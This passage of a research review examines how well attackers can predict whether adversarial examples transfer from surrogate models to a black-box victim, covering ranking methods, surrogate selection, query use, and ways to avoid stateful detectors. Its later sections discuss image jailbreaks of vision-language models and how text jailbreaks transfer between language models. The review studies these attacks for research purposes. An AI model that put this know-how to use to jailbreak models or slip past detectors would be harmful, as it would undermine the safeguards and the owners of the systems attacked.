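| Both succeeded | 7% |

Assuming the two surrogates did equally well, an example succeeded about 43% of the time when its counterpart succeeded and about 12% of the time when its counterpart failed. Among pairs where at least one example succeeded, both succeeded 27% of the time, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the outcomes were independent.

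The breakdown doesn't fit the second experiment, though. A 73% rate of shared failures would limit each surrogate's success rate to 27%, but the average in the second experiment was 36%. Either the new surrogates produced worse examples or the two experiments counted success differently.

This experiment also doesn't test whether scoring surrogates work. It compares two perturbations made on different networks, whereas an attacker using scoring surrogates tests one finished example on several networks. Levy and colleagues argue that averaging over several surrogates reduces the influence of any one network's random weights. Changing one surrogate has a large effect, which is a good reason to use many but doesn't show that their average is uninformative.

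### Neural networks against random forests

In the last experiment, the attacker didn't know what kind of model the victim was. Katzir and Elovici took adversarial examples made on an MNIST network and tested them on 100 random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees. The examples fooled 74% of the forests on average, compared with 8% of the networks. The standard deviation was 0.37 across all examples and 0.13 among examples from one image.

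They found a correlation of 0.24 between the share of networks and the share of forests that each example fooled. They describe the shares as practically independent and conclude that an attacker can't use one kind of model to predict transfer to another.

However, the correlation couldn't have been much higher. A correlation of 1 would require the two shares to rise and fall in proportion, which is impossible when most examples fool hardly any networks but nearly three quarters of the forests. With these averages and standard deviations, the highest possible correlation is about 0.31, and reaching it would require every example that fooled any network to fool every forest.

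With a correlation of 0.24, an example that fools a randomly chosen network has about a 94% chance of fooling a randomly chosen forest, up from 74% for an average example. This assumes that all the figures are for untargeted attacks. The paper describes the comparison as targeted, but its 0.08 average for the networks is for untargeted attacks.

Katzir and Elovici also argue that forests are harder to predict than networks because the shares vary more. But most of this variation is between examples, so testing them on another forest would help the attacker tell which ones are likely to transfer. By the formula above, an example that fools one forest has about a 92% chance of fooling another, compared with about 21% for an example that doesn't fool the first.

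### Examples that stop at the surrogate's boundary

All four experiments used a version of the attack from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which moves along a model's decision boundary towards the original image. Katzir and Elovici had full access to their surrogate, so they computed the boundary's direction instead of estimating it from queries.

They chose this attack because it produces many different perturbations of one image, all very close to the surrogate's boundary. Such examples reveal small differences between models' boundaries, but an attacker who wants an example to transfer would usually move it further past the surrogate's boundary.

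Suppose that, in one direction from the original image, the surrogate's boundary is at a distance of 1.0 and the boundaries of five victims are at 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.5. An attack that stops at 1.01 fools the surrogate and one victim. If it continues to 1.5 in the same direction, it fools four of the victims. A boundary attack also looks for a direction in which the surrogate's boundary is unusually close, so the victims' boundaries in that direction will probably be farther away.

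*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) makes the same distinction between attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation and attacks that use the whole budget to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. The second kind tends to transfer better. On CIFAR-10, Katzir and Elovici's experiment averaged 36%, while Levy and colleagues found 92% for PGD in 2022 when the surrogate and victim had the same design.

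The two sets of tests used different networks, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole gap. Using the whole budget isn't always enough, since few PGD examples transferred between ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Still, the low averages in Katzir and Elovici's experiments probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Moving an example further past the boundary can also make the outcome easier to predict, because an example well past most victims' boundaries has an S close to 1, so the victim's initial weights matter less.

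### What certainty would require

More scoring surrogates can give a better estimate of S, but they can't make success certain. Suppose the attacker picks an example in advance and it fools n surrogates, all independent random draws from F. With 95% confidence, its expected transferability is then at least

0.05^(1/n)

If an adversarial example fools every surrogate in a random sample from the population of models that includes the victim, the 95% lower confidence bound on its transfer rate across that population is 37% for three surrogates, 97% for 100 and 99.9% for 3,000. The bound never reaches 100%, however many surrogates are tested, and the assurance is weaker if the example was chosen as the best of many candidates.

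An attacker who knew an ordinary victim's weights could predict transfer with certainty, but some victims are random by design. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) proposes a defence that keeps a pool of networks and answers each query with one chosen at random. Even an attacker who knew every network in the pool could only calculate the probability of transfer, unless the example fooled all of them or none.

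Conversely, an attacker who doesn't know the weights can sometimes have an attack that is guaranteed to work on every defender with limited computing resources. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) call this a transferable attack in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* The attacker never sees the defender's model, but sends the defender a batch of inputs that the defender often gets wrong and can't tell from ordinary ones. The paper proves that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either such an attack or a defence that withstands every attacker with limited resources. The side with the guarantee needs roughly the square of its opponents' resources.

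That guarantee is about the average error over a batch, which is 21% in one worked example, so no single input is certain to succeed. The theorem also doesn't prove that such an attack exists for photographs, or that it would stay within a small perturbation budget. But it does show that keeping the weights secret isn't enough to make a victim's behaviour unpredictable.

### Where the two positions conflict

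Levy and colleagues agree with Katzir and Elovici that a black-box attacker can't be certain whether an adversarial example will transfer to one particular victim. The ranking papers therefore treat the victim as a random draw, and they cite Katzir and Elovici's paper as evidence that prediction is difficult.

Katzir and Elovici deny that tests on other models can help, but their own figures suggest that such tests are informative. Levy and colleagues' experiment with ImageNet ResNet-50s is a more direct test because the surrogates and victims again differed only in their initial weights. The few highest-ranked examples nearly always transferred.

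Their conclusions about the danger to real systems also conflict, partly because they consider different attackers. Someone who can choose among 1,000 images needs only a few that transfer well, so a low average matters little. The traveller at the airport can't choose a different face. If perturbations of that face differ as little as perturbations of one MNIST image did, ranking them would help very little, and Katzir and Elovici's pessimism is more convincing. Even then, scoring surrogates could help the traveller decide whether to try at all.

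## How much does a small number of queries add?

Queries to the victim can reveal how it differs from similar models, which an attacker can't learn by scoring surrogates. Some attackers can send a few queries even if thousands would be too expensive or too conspicuous. In the experiments so far, using queries to choose a surrogate or adjust an attack has added little to what attackers could learn from their own models. Using queries to check whether an example works is more useful, though each failed check may alert the victim's owner.

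### Measuring transfer by the size of the perturbation

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, studied how an attacker should choose the surrogate used to generate adversarial examples. They argue that the success rate is misleading because it doesn't measure how much the attacker had to change the image. For example, only a large perturbation fools a robust surrogate, and a perturbation that large will fool most weaker victims whatever its direction.

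They therefore take only the direction of the perturbation from the surrogate and measure how far the attacker must go in that direction to fool the victim. The distortion is

dist(x′, x) = ‖x′ − x‖₂ / √N

where N is the number of pixel values in the image. This is the root mean square change on the 0–255 scale.

They compare the result with two other attacks on the same victim, a white-box attack and a black-box attack that sees only the victim's predicted labels. Let D be the average distortion each attack needs over a set of images. The transferability measure is then

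T = (D_black-box − D_transfer) / (D_black-box − D_white-box)

A transfer attack scores 1 if it needs as little distortion as the white-box attack and 0 if it needs as much as the black-box attack. Suppose the white-box attack needs an average distortion of 1 and the black-box attack needs 10. A transfer attack that needs 5.5 scores 0.5, and one that needs 12 scores −0.22.

To score 0, a transfer attack must match the best result from 6,000 queries, because Maho and colleagues ran three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries each and kept the best result for each image. They conclude from their low scores that transfer is much less of a threat than people assume. That conclusion applies to models whose owners allow thousands of near-identical queries. If the owner would notice the queries, the attacker can't use the black-box attacks, and even a transfer attack with a negative score may be the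 best one available.

### The choice of surrogate depends on the image

Maho and colleagues used 48 ImageNet models, each as both surrogate and victim, and 100 photographs that all 48 classified correctly. Their main attack, DI, randomly transforms the image while computing the perturbation so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on one surrogate.

Most pairs of models had a negative T. A small vision transformer, a version of PiT, was a good surrogate for every victim, while the convolutional network DPN-68b was always a bad one. Adversarial examples often transferred well between models from the same family, with scores of about 0.7 within the MobileNetV2 and RexNet families. But there were exceptions, such as an EfficientNet that was a better surrogate for one MixNet than another MixNet was.

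In the rest of the study, Maho and colleagues excluded surrogates from the victim's own family, which left about 45 per victim. A surrogate picked at random gave an average T below zero. For one victim, CoatLite-small, a random surrogate had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack.

The best surrogate also varied from image to image. Even when one surrogate was clearly the best overall, another was better for about 40% of images, and this share rose with the number of surrogates available. An attacker who knew the best single surrogate for a victim and used it for every image would still score below 0.5. Some images were hard for every attack, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that transfer depends heavily on the original image.

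### How FiT chooses a surrogate

Maho and colleagues' selection score, FiT, combines information about the victim with information about the image. For a surrogate s, a victim v and an image x,

FiT(s, v, x) = ModSim(s, v) × TransQ(s, x)

The attacker computes this for every available surrogate and uses the one with the highest score.

ModSim measures how similar the surrogate is to the victim:

ModSim(s, v) = 1 − Dist(s, v)

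Dist is a distance between 0 and 1, taken from a fingerprinting method that developers use to recognise stolen copies of their models. The attacker sends 200 unaltered photographs to the victim and compares its labels with the surrogate's. The more closely the two sets of labels depend on each other, the smaller the distance. The estimate stopped improving after about 200 photographs. The attacker needs to send the photographs only once per victim, regardless of how many images they later attack. Because the photographs are not near-copies of one another, a stateful detector has little to match.

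ModSim alone can't fully predict transfer. Its score for two models is the same whichever one is the surrogate, although transfer between them differs by direction, and using it means choosing the same surrogate for every image.

TransQ measures how well the surrogate's perturbation of this image works on the attacker's own models:

TransQ(s, x) = 1 / (average of dⱼ(s, x) over the attacker's models j)

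Here dⱼ(s, x) is the smallest distortion that fools model j in the direction given by s. Computing it takes no queries to the victim. Like HET, TransQ tests a perturbation on other models, but it uses distortion rather than confidence.

Suppose surrogate A's perturbation needs an average distortion of 4 and surrogate B's needs 5, so their TransQ scores are 0.25 and 0.20. If A's similarity to the victim is 0.3 and B's is 0.5, their FiT scores are 0.075 and 0.10. The attacker chooses B, even though A's perturbation did better on the attacker's own models.

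Maho and colleagues also tried a version of TransQ with the same form as T, averaged over models instead of images. This version can be negative, which causes a problem when it is multiplied by similarity to get the FiT score. If two surrogates both have a TransQ of −0.2, the one with a similarity of 0.9 scores −0.18 and the one with a similarity of 0.1 scores −0.02, so the attacker would choose the surrogate less like the victim. This matters only when every surrogate has a negative score, and in practice the two versions gave nearly the same results.

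### What the 200 queries added

The table shows the average T for each way of choosing surrogates. TAIG and DWP are two other attacks designed to transfer. For the last column, the attacker made examples on three surrogates together. "Best possible" means the attacker always makes the right choice, which would require testing every option on the victim.

| How the attacker chose | DI | TAIG | DWP | DI, three surrogates |
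|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.43 |
| By success on the attacker's other models | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 | 0.53 |
| By similarity to the victim (200 queries) | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| By TransQ (no queries) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| By FiT (200 queries) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Best possible | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Similarity is useful if the attacker has nothing else. With DI and one surrogate, it achieved half of the possible improvement over random choice. But TransQ achieved 79% of it without any queries, and adding the similarity measurement raised this only to 82%. The gain of 0.02 is small compared with the spread Maho and colleagues report around these averages (0.15 for TransQ and 0.13 for FiT). It is probably real, since FiT was slightly ahead of TransQ in every column, but few attackers would reveal themselves by sending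 queries to get it.

Extra computation on the attacker's own computer improved the score more than the 200 queries did. An attacker who made examples on three random surrogates scored 0.43, slightly better than one who used FiT to choose a single surrogate. When Maho and colleagues let FiT choose the attack as well as the surrogate, with four ordinary white-box attacks among the options, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.48, four times the gain from the queries. The ordinary attacks did poorly on average (PGD scored −0.01 with FiT), but they sometimes beat DI on images that needed little distortion.

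More surrogates weren't always better. Against one victim, an ensemble of 20 random models scored 0.47, while three models that FiT selected scored 0.56.

The experiment may understate how useful similarity can be, because none of the surrogates came from the victim's family. Within some families, T was about 0.7, well above the 0.52 that a perfect choice of surrogate achieved in the main test. If an attacker owned models from many families, including the victim's, 200 photographs might be enough to identify the right one. Maho and colleagues don't report FiT scores for that case.

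### Why success on other models was a poor guide

For single surrogates, choosing the one whose examples fooled the most other models did worse than random choice with all three attacks. One possible reason, based on Maho and colleagues' argument about large perturbations, is that an example can fool more models just because its distortion is larger. Suppose surrogate A's example has a distortion of 2 and fools five of the attacker's ten models, while surrogate B's has a distortion of 8 and fools nine. The attacker chooses B, but A has the better direction if its perturbation would also fool nine models when scaled up to 3.

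A count of successes also doesn't measure how much more distortion the failed examples needed. Two surrogates may each fool nine models out of ten, but one may need a distortion of 10 to fool the last model and the other may need 100. T is based on average distortion, so a few extreme cases can lower it a lot.

In Maho and colleagues' example, a photograph of a tram, the best surrogate's direction fooled the victim with a distortion of 6.94, and the surrogate that FiT chose needed 7.50. A random surrogate needed 33.3, which left visible noise, and the worst needed 128.7, which destroyed the image.

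The result doesn't contradict Levy and colleagues, who also tested examples on other models. Every example in one of their rankings had the same perturbation budget, so an example couldn't rank higher because the attacker had allowed it a larger change. They wanted to know whether an example would work within that budget, whereas T measures how small a successful perturbation can be. With the budget of 4/255 that they used on ImageNet, for example, distortion can't exceed 4, so none of the tram's four directions would have fooled the victim.

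### The queries that the measure leaves out

All these scores assume that the attacker finds the smallest distortion along the chosen direction that fools the victim. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that this favours transfer attacks, since in practice the attacker needs a few more queries to find that distortion.

The attacker could do this by repeatedly halving the range. If a distortion of 16 is known to work, seven queries locate the smallest successful distortion to within 0.125, provided the victim's label changes only once as the distortion increases. These queries are copies of one image with different amounts of the same perturbation. Stateful detectors check for this kind of similarity, so the seven queries may be riskier than the 200 ordinary photographs.

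An attacker with one attempt has to fix the distortion in advance. A larger distortion is more likely to work but easier for a person to see. The attacker could choose one using their own models, for example one that fools 95% of them. The study doesn't test this, so the TransQ score of 0.38 shows only that an attacker can choose a good surrogate without queries. It isn't the result an attacker would get without any queries.

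### Refining an attack on the victim

An attacker can also use queries to adjust the example itself. The attacker makes an example on a weighted combination of surrogates, sends it to the victim, and uses the victim's output to change the weights before trying again. This should take far fewer queries than searching over every pixel, because there are only a few weights to adjust. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports success rates above 99% for untargeted attacks with one or two queries per image on average, and above 90% for targeted attacks with about three.

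Refinement can't have helped the untargeted attack much. If the attack averaged 1.5 queries, including the successful one, at least half of the successful examples must have worked on the first query. The attack used a pool of 20 surrogates, which may explain much of its success.

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refinement with queries helps. It argues that earlier evaluations used surrogates too similar to the victim, rarely included robust victims, and didn't check whether the queries were necessary. The methods it compared had originally used from 3 to 20 surrogates, so differences in their published success rates may reflect the surrogates rather than the methods.

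The benchmark by Brau and colleagues covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The surrogates belong to the same family as the victim in some settings, while in others they come from different families or the victim is a robust model. The benchmark also includes simple baselines, some of which never query the victim. One baseline gives every surrogate equal weight and uses queries only to check whether the example works.

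Refinement offered ["little to no benefit"](#).

Brau and colleagues found that equal weights did at least as well, and that an attacker who used queries only to check for success did better than one who used them to change the weights. A likely reason is that refinement also gives the attacker several tries, which help even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. Comparing refinement with a method that gets only one try would therefore overstate the gain from refinement itself.

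The choice of surrogates mattered much more. Success rates were high with surrogates from the victim's family and much lower with surrogates from other families, where the existing methods did worse than the baselines. This supports the suggestion that Maho and colleagues would have found similarity more useful if they had kept surrogates from the victim's family.

The benchmark doesn't rule out a better way to refine attacks. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* had already criticised earlier methods as needlessly complicated and proposed a simpler search that follows the surrogate's gradients. But Brau and colleagues included that search in their comparison, and they report that the baselines beat existing methods in every scenario.

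### Spending queries on the easiest images first

An attacker with many images can also save queries by choosing which to attack first. Suya, Evans and Tian hypothesized in *Adversaries Don’t Care About Averages* that some images need far fewer queries than others and that an attacker can identify them. If so, the average number of queries per image would overstate how many such an attacker needs.

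Suppose an attacker has 1,000 images and needs ten adversarial examples. Examples made from 100 of the images transfer immediately and need one query each, while the other 900 images need 2,000 queries each. The average is about 1,800 queries per image, so ten images picked at random would take about 18,000 queries, compared with ten queries for the ten easiest.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2020) combines this idea with transfer. The attacker makes candidates on local models and uses them as starting points for a query-based search. The attacker also uses the labels the victim returns to tune the local models, which then produce better candidates. The attacker queries the most promising images first. Suya and colleagues report that this reliably finds adversarial examples with a handful of queries, and that the number of queries per success can be orders of magnitude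 lower than the average over all images.

*TransferBench* also includes the hybrid attack. The benchmark measures success rates and average queries per success, so it doesn't show how much an attacker gains by attacking only the easiest images.

Ranking examples could save queries even without a query-based search. On ImageNet, Levy and colleagues report success rates of 33% for unranked examples and 98% for the top 5% ranked by HET. At those rates, an attacker who tries each example once and moves on to a different image after a failure would have about two failures per success without ranking, and about one failure per 50 successes with it. The queries would also be of different images, which makes them harder for a stateful detector to link. An attacker with only one image can't save queries in this way.

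## Do the predictions hold across architectures and kinds of model?

Levy and colleagues' scoring surrogates had a lot in common with the victims, including their training images. Many attackers can't count on that similarity, because the victim may have a different architecture or different training data, or may be a chatbot rather than an image classifier. Most researchers try to predict how often examples transfer between two given models. That rate helps an attacker choose a surrogate, but it can't rank individual examples because it gives them all the same chance of success. Far fewer experiments test whether anyone can rank examples for a victim that differs greatly from the surrogates.

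### Aligned gradients

Two models may share weaknesses because they learned from the same data, started from the same pretrained network or process inputs in the same way. Any of these could make their gradients point in similar directions. Demontis, Melis and colleagues worked out why this matters in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the original image and g the gradient of the victim's. With an L2 budget of ε, a one-step attack moves the image a distance ε in the direction of ĝ. If the victim's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by about

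ε · S · R

where S = ‖g‖₂ is the size of the victim's gradient and

R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂)

is the gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack on the victim would raise the loss by ε · S, so R is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. If a white-box attack raises the loss by 2 and R is 0.3, the transfer attack raises it by 0.6.

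This helps explain how examples can transfer between ImageNet models whose gradients are almost at right angles. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Gradients at an angle of 87 degrees have a cosine of 0.05, about 19 times as much. A cosine of 0.05 is enough to fool the victim if a white-box attack on it would need only a twentieth of the budget.

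Demontis and colleagues also measured how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when they retrain the surrogate on a different sample of the same data:

V = E[loss²] − (E[loss])², averaged over training samples

If V is high, the attack may have reached a peak in the loss that exists only because of one particular training sample, and the victim model probably has no such peak.

They tested these measures on handwritten 8s and 9s, training surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks built on better-aligned surrogates came closer to matching a white-box attack, and the correlation was statistically significant. For each type of model, simpler versions were usually better surrogates because their loss varied less between training samples. Simpler victims, which had smaller gradients, were harder to fool. The main findings also held for Android malware, where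 the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app.

Random forests were an exception. Almost any surrogate could fool them on digits with small perturbations. In one tree, a node checked whether a pixel's value was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed the label by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests resisted the malware attack much better because it changed only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree. Sensitivity to tiny pixel changes may also be why Katzir and Elovici's adversarial digits fooled random forests so much more often than neural networks.

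An attacker can't compute S or R for a black-box victim, because both require the victim's gradient. They can still follow the advice to use a simple surrogate. S and R are defined for each image, but Demontis and colleagues averaged them over many images, so their results describe pairs of models rather than individual images.

### Similar representations

Another way to compare two models is to look at how they represent the same inputs internally. CKA, the measure that Cox and Bunzel recommend for choosing surrogates, works as follows:

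1. Run the same N inputs through both models and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. For each model, subtract the average activation and build an N × N table, K, of how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs.
3. Compare the two tables.

In the common linear version, the last step is

CKA = Σ K₁K₂ / √(Σ K₁² · Σ K₂²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The result is near 1 if the same inputs have similar activations in both models, and near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The layers can have different numbers of neurons because the formula uses only the tables.

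Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared CKA with the success of 14 attacks between 20 convolutional networks. Using four kinds of correlation, they found no attack for which CKA consistently predicted transfer. A version of CKA that compared only layers at similar depths did no better.

A decision tree, a model that predicts by applying a series of simple tests to its inputs, did give accurate predictions for some attacks. Its inputs were the similarity scores and each network's number of layers. But it worked only for black-box attacks and for Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose success rates had a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so always predicting the average would also have given a very small error. The tree may also have used the number of layers to identify individual networks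 and learn how vulnerable each one was.

Klause and Bunzel's success rates are puzzling. Targeted PGD examples transferred more often than untargeted ones (75% against 46%), whereas Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples rarely transfer. Several attacks also succeeded more often on other networks than the 87% average on the networks they were made on. Klause and Bunzel may have counted success in an unusual way, so their experiment is weak evidence for or against CKA.

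One of their findings agrees with the work on gradients. AlexNet, an old and simple network, was the best surrogate for eight of the 14 attacks. The large network RegNet_X_32GF was the easiest to fool with all 14 attacks but the worst surrogate for eight. CKA gives a pair of models the same score whichever one is the surrogate, so it can't capture such differences.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Ordinary collections of models make it hard to tell which shared property matters, since models with the same architecture often share training data too. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira avoided this problem by training a detector for every combination of three properties:

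- six backbones, of which three were convolutional networks (ResNet34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three were transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T)
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet photographs or on face recognition
- five sets of manipulated images: swapped faces, reenacted expressions, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, and all four together

The 60 detectors gave 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and victim. For each detector, two attacks (AutoAttack and CW-EOT) perturbed 2,000 manipulated images within an L∞ budget of 8/255 so that the detector would classify them as authentic. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks. CW-EOT makes the detector classify the image as authentic by a set margin, even after small random rotations, shifts, resizing and noise.

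Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector used to create them. Against other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7% of the time on average and CW-EOT 20%. Mamede and colleagues measured how much each shared property raised the transfer rate. For instance, they isolated the effect of the backbone by comparing pairs of detectors that had the same combination of pretraining and training data but differed in whether their backbones matched. The table shows the increases in percentage points.

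| What surrogate and victim shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad architecture (both convolutional or both transformers, but different backbones) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The differences between the attacks were also significant, except for broad architecture. Leaving out any one backbone or training set didn't change which properties mattered most for each attack.

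So no single similarity rule would have worked for both attacks. An attacker using AutoAttack should have looked for a surrogate with the victim's backbone, while matching the victim's pretraining would have helped more with CW-EOT. CW-EOT's random transformations may explain the difference. A perturbation that must still work after them can't depend too closely on how one backbone processes exact pixel positions, so it may rely more on features learned from the data. Mamede and colleagues didn't measure gradients or representations, so they couldn't test this kind of explanation.

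Sharing training data didn't always help examples transfer. The training data for the detectors trained on all four manipulations included the edited faces, yet CW-EOT examples transferred between them and the edited-face detectors only 13% to 14% of the time. Among detectors trained on all four, the rate was 37%.

The size of these effects may be specific to the detectors tested, which weren't very good. Given a random fake and a random authentic image, the average detector rated the fake as more suspicious only 75% of the time on the full mixture of manipulations, and 63% of the time on a second collection. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of a backbone from random variation between training runs.

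If shared pretraining matters as much for the X-ray and road-sign models in HET's main tests, both the transfer rates and the rankings would probably be worse for a victim with different pretraining.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on other ImageNet models. The table shows their results averaged over three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers.

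| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 29% | 12% |
| Momentum | 50% | 23% |
| VMI-FGSM | 65% | 47% |
| EMI-FGSM | 77% | 44% |
| GRA | 83% | 63% |

VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, and EMI-FGSM averages gradients at several points along the previous direction. GRA is another gradient-based attack.

Every attack fooled transformers less often than convolutional networks, but the size of the gap varied. Plain iteration succeeded about 2.4 times as often on convolutional networks as on transformers, compared with 1.3 times for GRA. Part of the gap between architectures therefore comes from attacks that overfit to one surrogate. The ranking of attacks also depended on the victim, with EMI-FGSM well ahead of VMI-FGSM against convolutional networks but slightly behind it against transformers.

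The transformers also differed from one another. GRA fooled ViT 46% of the time and Visformer 73%. Visformer also uses convolutions, which may make it more like ResNet-50. "Transformer" is therefore a crude description of a victim. The deepfake experiment supports this, since sharing a broad architecture added much less than sharing the exact backbone.

These examples all came from a convolutional surrogate, so they can't show whether transfer is equally hard in the other direction. Mamede and colleagues tested both directions and found no significant difference for either attack. In the 48-model experiment by Maho and colleagues, one small vision transformer was a good surrogate for every victim. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model therefore has no clear reason to prefer convolutional surrogates.

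Ranking can also work when the average transfer rate is low. In Levy and colleagues' ImageNet tests, HET worked well even between convolutional networks and transformers, although when the victim was a ViT, the surrogates used for scoring always included another ViT.

### When no scoring surrogate resembles the victim

Nobody appears to have tested HET with scoring surrogates that were all deliberately unlike the victim, but the deepfake experiment puts an upper limit on what any score could achieve in that setting. Mamede and colleagues imagined an attacker who could try every available perturbation of an image on the victim and keep the best. With both attacks and all 59 other detectors, this attacker succeeded on 96% of images on average. The average fell to 64% without surrogates that shared the victim's backbone or were trained on its complete set of manipulated images.

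For more than a third of the images, no perturbation from the less similar detectors worked, so no ranking of those perturbations could have helped. Part of the fall comes from having fewer candidates, since the restricted pool had only 60 or 80 perturbations of each image, depending on the victim, compared with 118 in the full pool (59 detectors and two attacks). An attacker who had to choose a perturbation without querying the victim would do worse than 64%, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

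A simple model, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows how ranking should get worse as the surrogates become less like the victim. Suppose each example has one strength on the scoring surrogates and another on the victim, and both follow bell curves. An example fools the victim if its strength on the victim passes a threshold. The attacker uses the 5% of examples that are strongest on the scoring surrogates.

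| Correlation between the two strengths | Success if 33% of all examples transfer | Success if 10% of all examples transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 24% |
| 0 | 33% | 10% |

On ImageNet, ranking with HET raised the success rate from 33% to 98%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83. Both the correlation and the share of examples that transfer are likely to be lower for a less similar victim. If the correlation fell to 0.5 and the share to 10%, ranking would still nearly quadruple the success rate, but most of the chosen examples would fail.

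An attacker with an exact copy of the victim model can still predict badly, because the system around the model may differ. A face-recognition system first uses a separate detector to find and crop the face. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, attacked and tested the same recognition model with seven face detectors. An attack called LowKey succeeded every time when the attacker and the system used the same detector, but only 22% of the time with the worst mismatched pair. When those two detectors swapped roles, it succeeded 95% of the time. The image-resizing method mattered much less.

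An attacker at an airport gate could therefore use several face detectors to prepare images for each scoring surrogate, much as Levy and colleagues compressed or resized images before scoring them. Croft and colleagues instead used different detectors when making the examples, which improved transfer by up to 27%.

### Vision-language models and the number of surrogates

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. It usually has a vision backbone that encodes the image, a language model that generates the answer, and a small network that connects them. In an image jailbreak, an attacker perturbs an image so that the model complies with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

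Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model it was made on, but none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision backbone or the same language model. An image made on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

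They then looked for cases where transfer should be easy. They gave four models identical starting weights and trained three of them on extra data. An image made on the fourth model transferred partially. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for how harmful and useful they were, and the image raised the average score on the other three models from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model used to make it. Further training also weakened the effect. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% scored without an attack. Images did not transfer at all to a model that differed only in having a second training stage.

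Schaeffer and colleagues made images using one, two or eight surrogates that were nearly identical to the victim, and transfer improved with each increase. Images made with eight surrogates were nearly as successful as a direct attack, except against the model with two training stages, where they still failed. The groups of two contained the models closest to the victim, so the six extra models helped even though they were probably less similar to it.

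As with image classifiers, more surrogates seem to help if they share something relevant with the victim, but eight that don't may be no better than one. Schaeffer and colleagues varied only the number of surrogates used to make the images, so their results don't show how much scoring the images with more surrogates would improve a ranking.

The task may also explain some of the failures. Each image had to work with many requests and produce a particular kind of answer, so the attack was closer to a targeted attack, which is harder to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

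*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests another reason. In an experiment on image classifiers, pixel perturbations transferred to other classifiers, but perturbations added directly to a network's internal activations transferred little or not at all. All classifiers receive the same pixels, but each represents information in its own internal coordinates, so a change designed for one network's coordinates has little effect in another's. A vision-language model turns an image into internal vectors before the language model uses it, so an image jailbreak may work more like a perturbation of activations.

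This is consistent with the idea that similar representations help transfer. CKA compares how two networks relate inputs to one another, so the networks can score highly even if their internal coordinates don't match. Each network encodes a pixel perturbation in its own way, but the perturbation may have a similar effect on both if those relations are similar.

### Language models

Text jailbreaks transfer more easily than image jailbreaks, and several groups have used representations to predict when text jailbreaks will transfer. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often prompts from one automated attack transferred between about a dozen open models from three families. They used a rank correlation to compare these rates with four measures of similarity.

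| Measure of similarity | Models from the same family | Models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | 0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | 0.57 | −0.30 |

Similarity predicted transfer very well within a model family, but between families, more similar models had less transfer on all four measures. Wertheizer and colleagues emphasise the within-family result, but an attacker who used it to choose a surrogate for a victim from another family would tend to choose a bad one.

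One possible explanation, which the measurements don't test, is that similarity doesn't measure how easy the victim is to fool. In the formula for gradients, the effect of an attack depends on S as well as R. Models in one family may be about equally vulnerable, so that similarity determines the outcome. Between families, differences in safety training could matter more than similarity.

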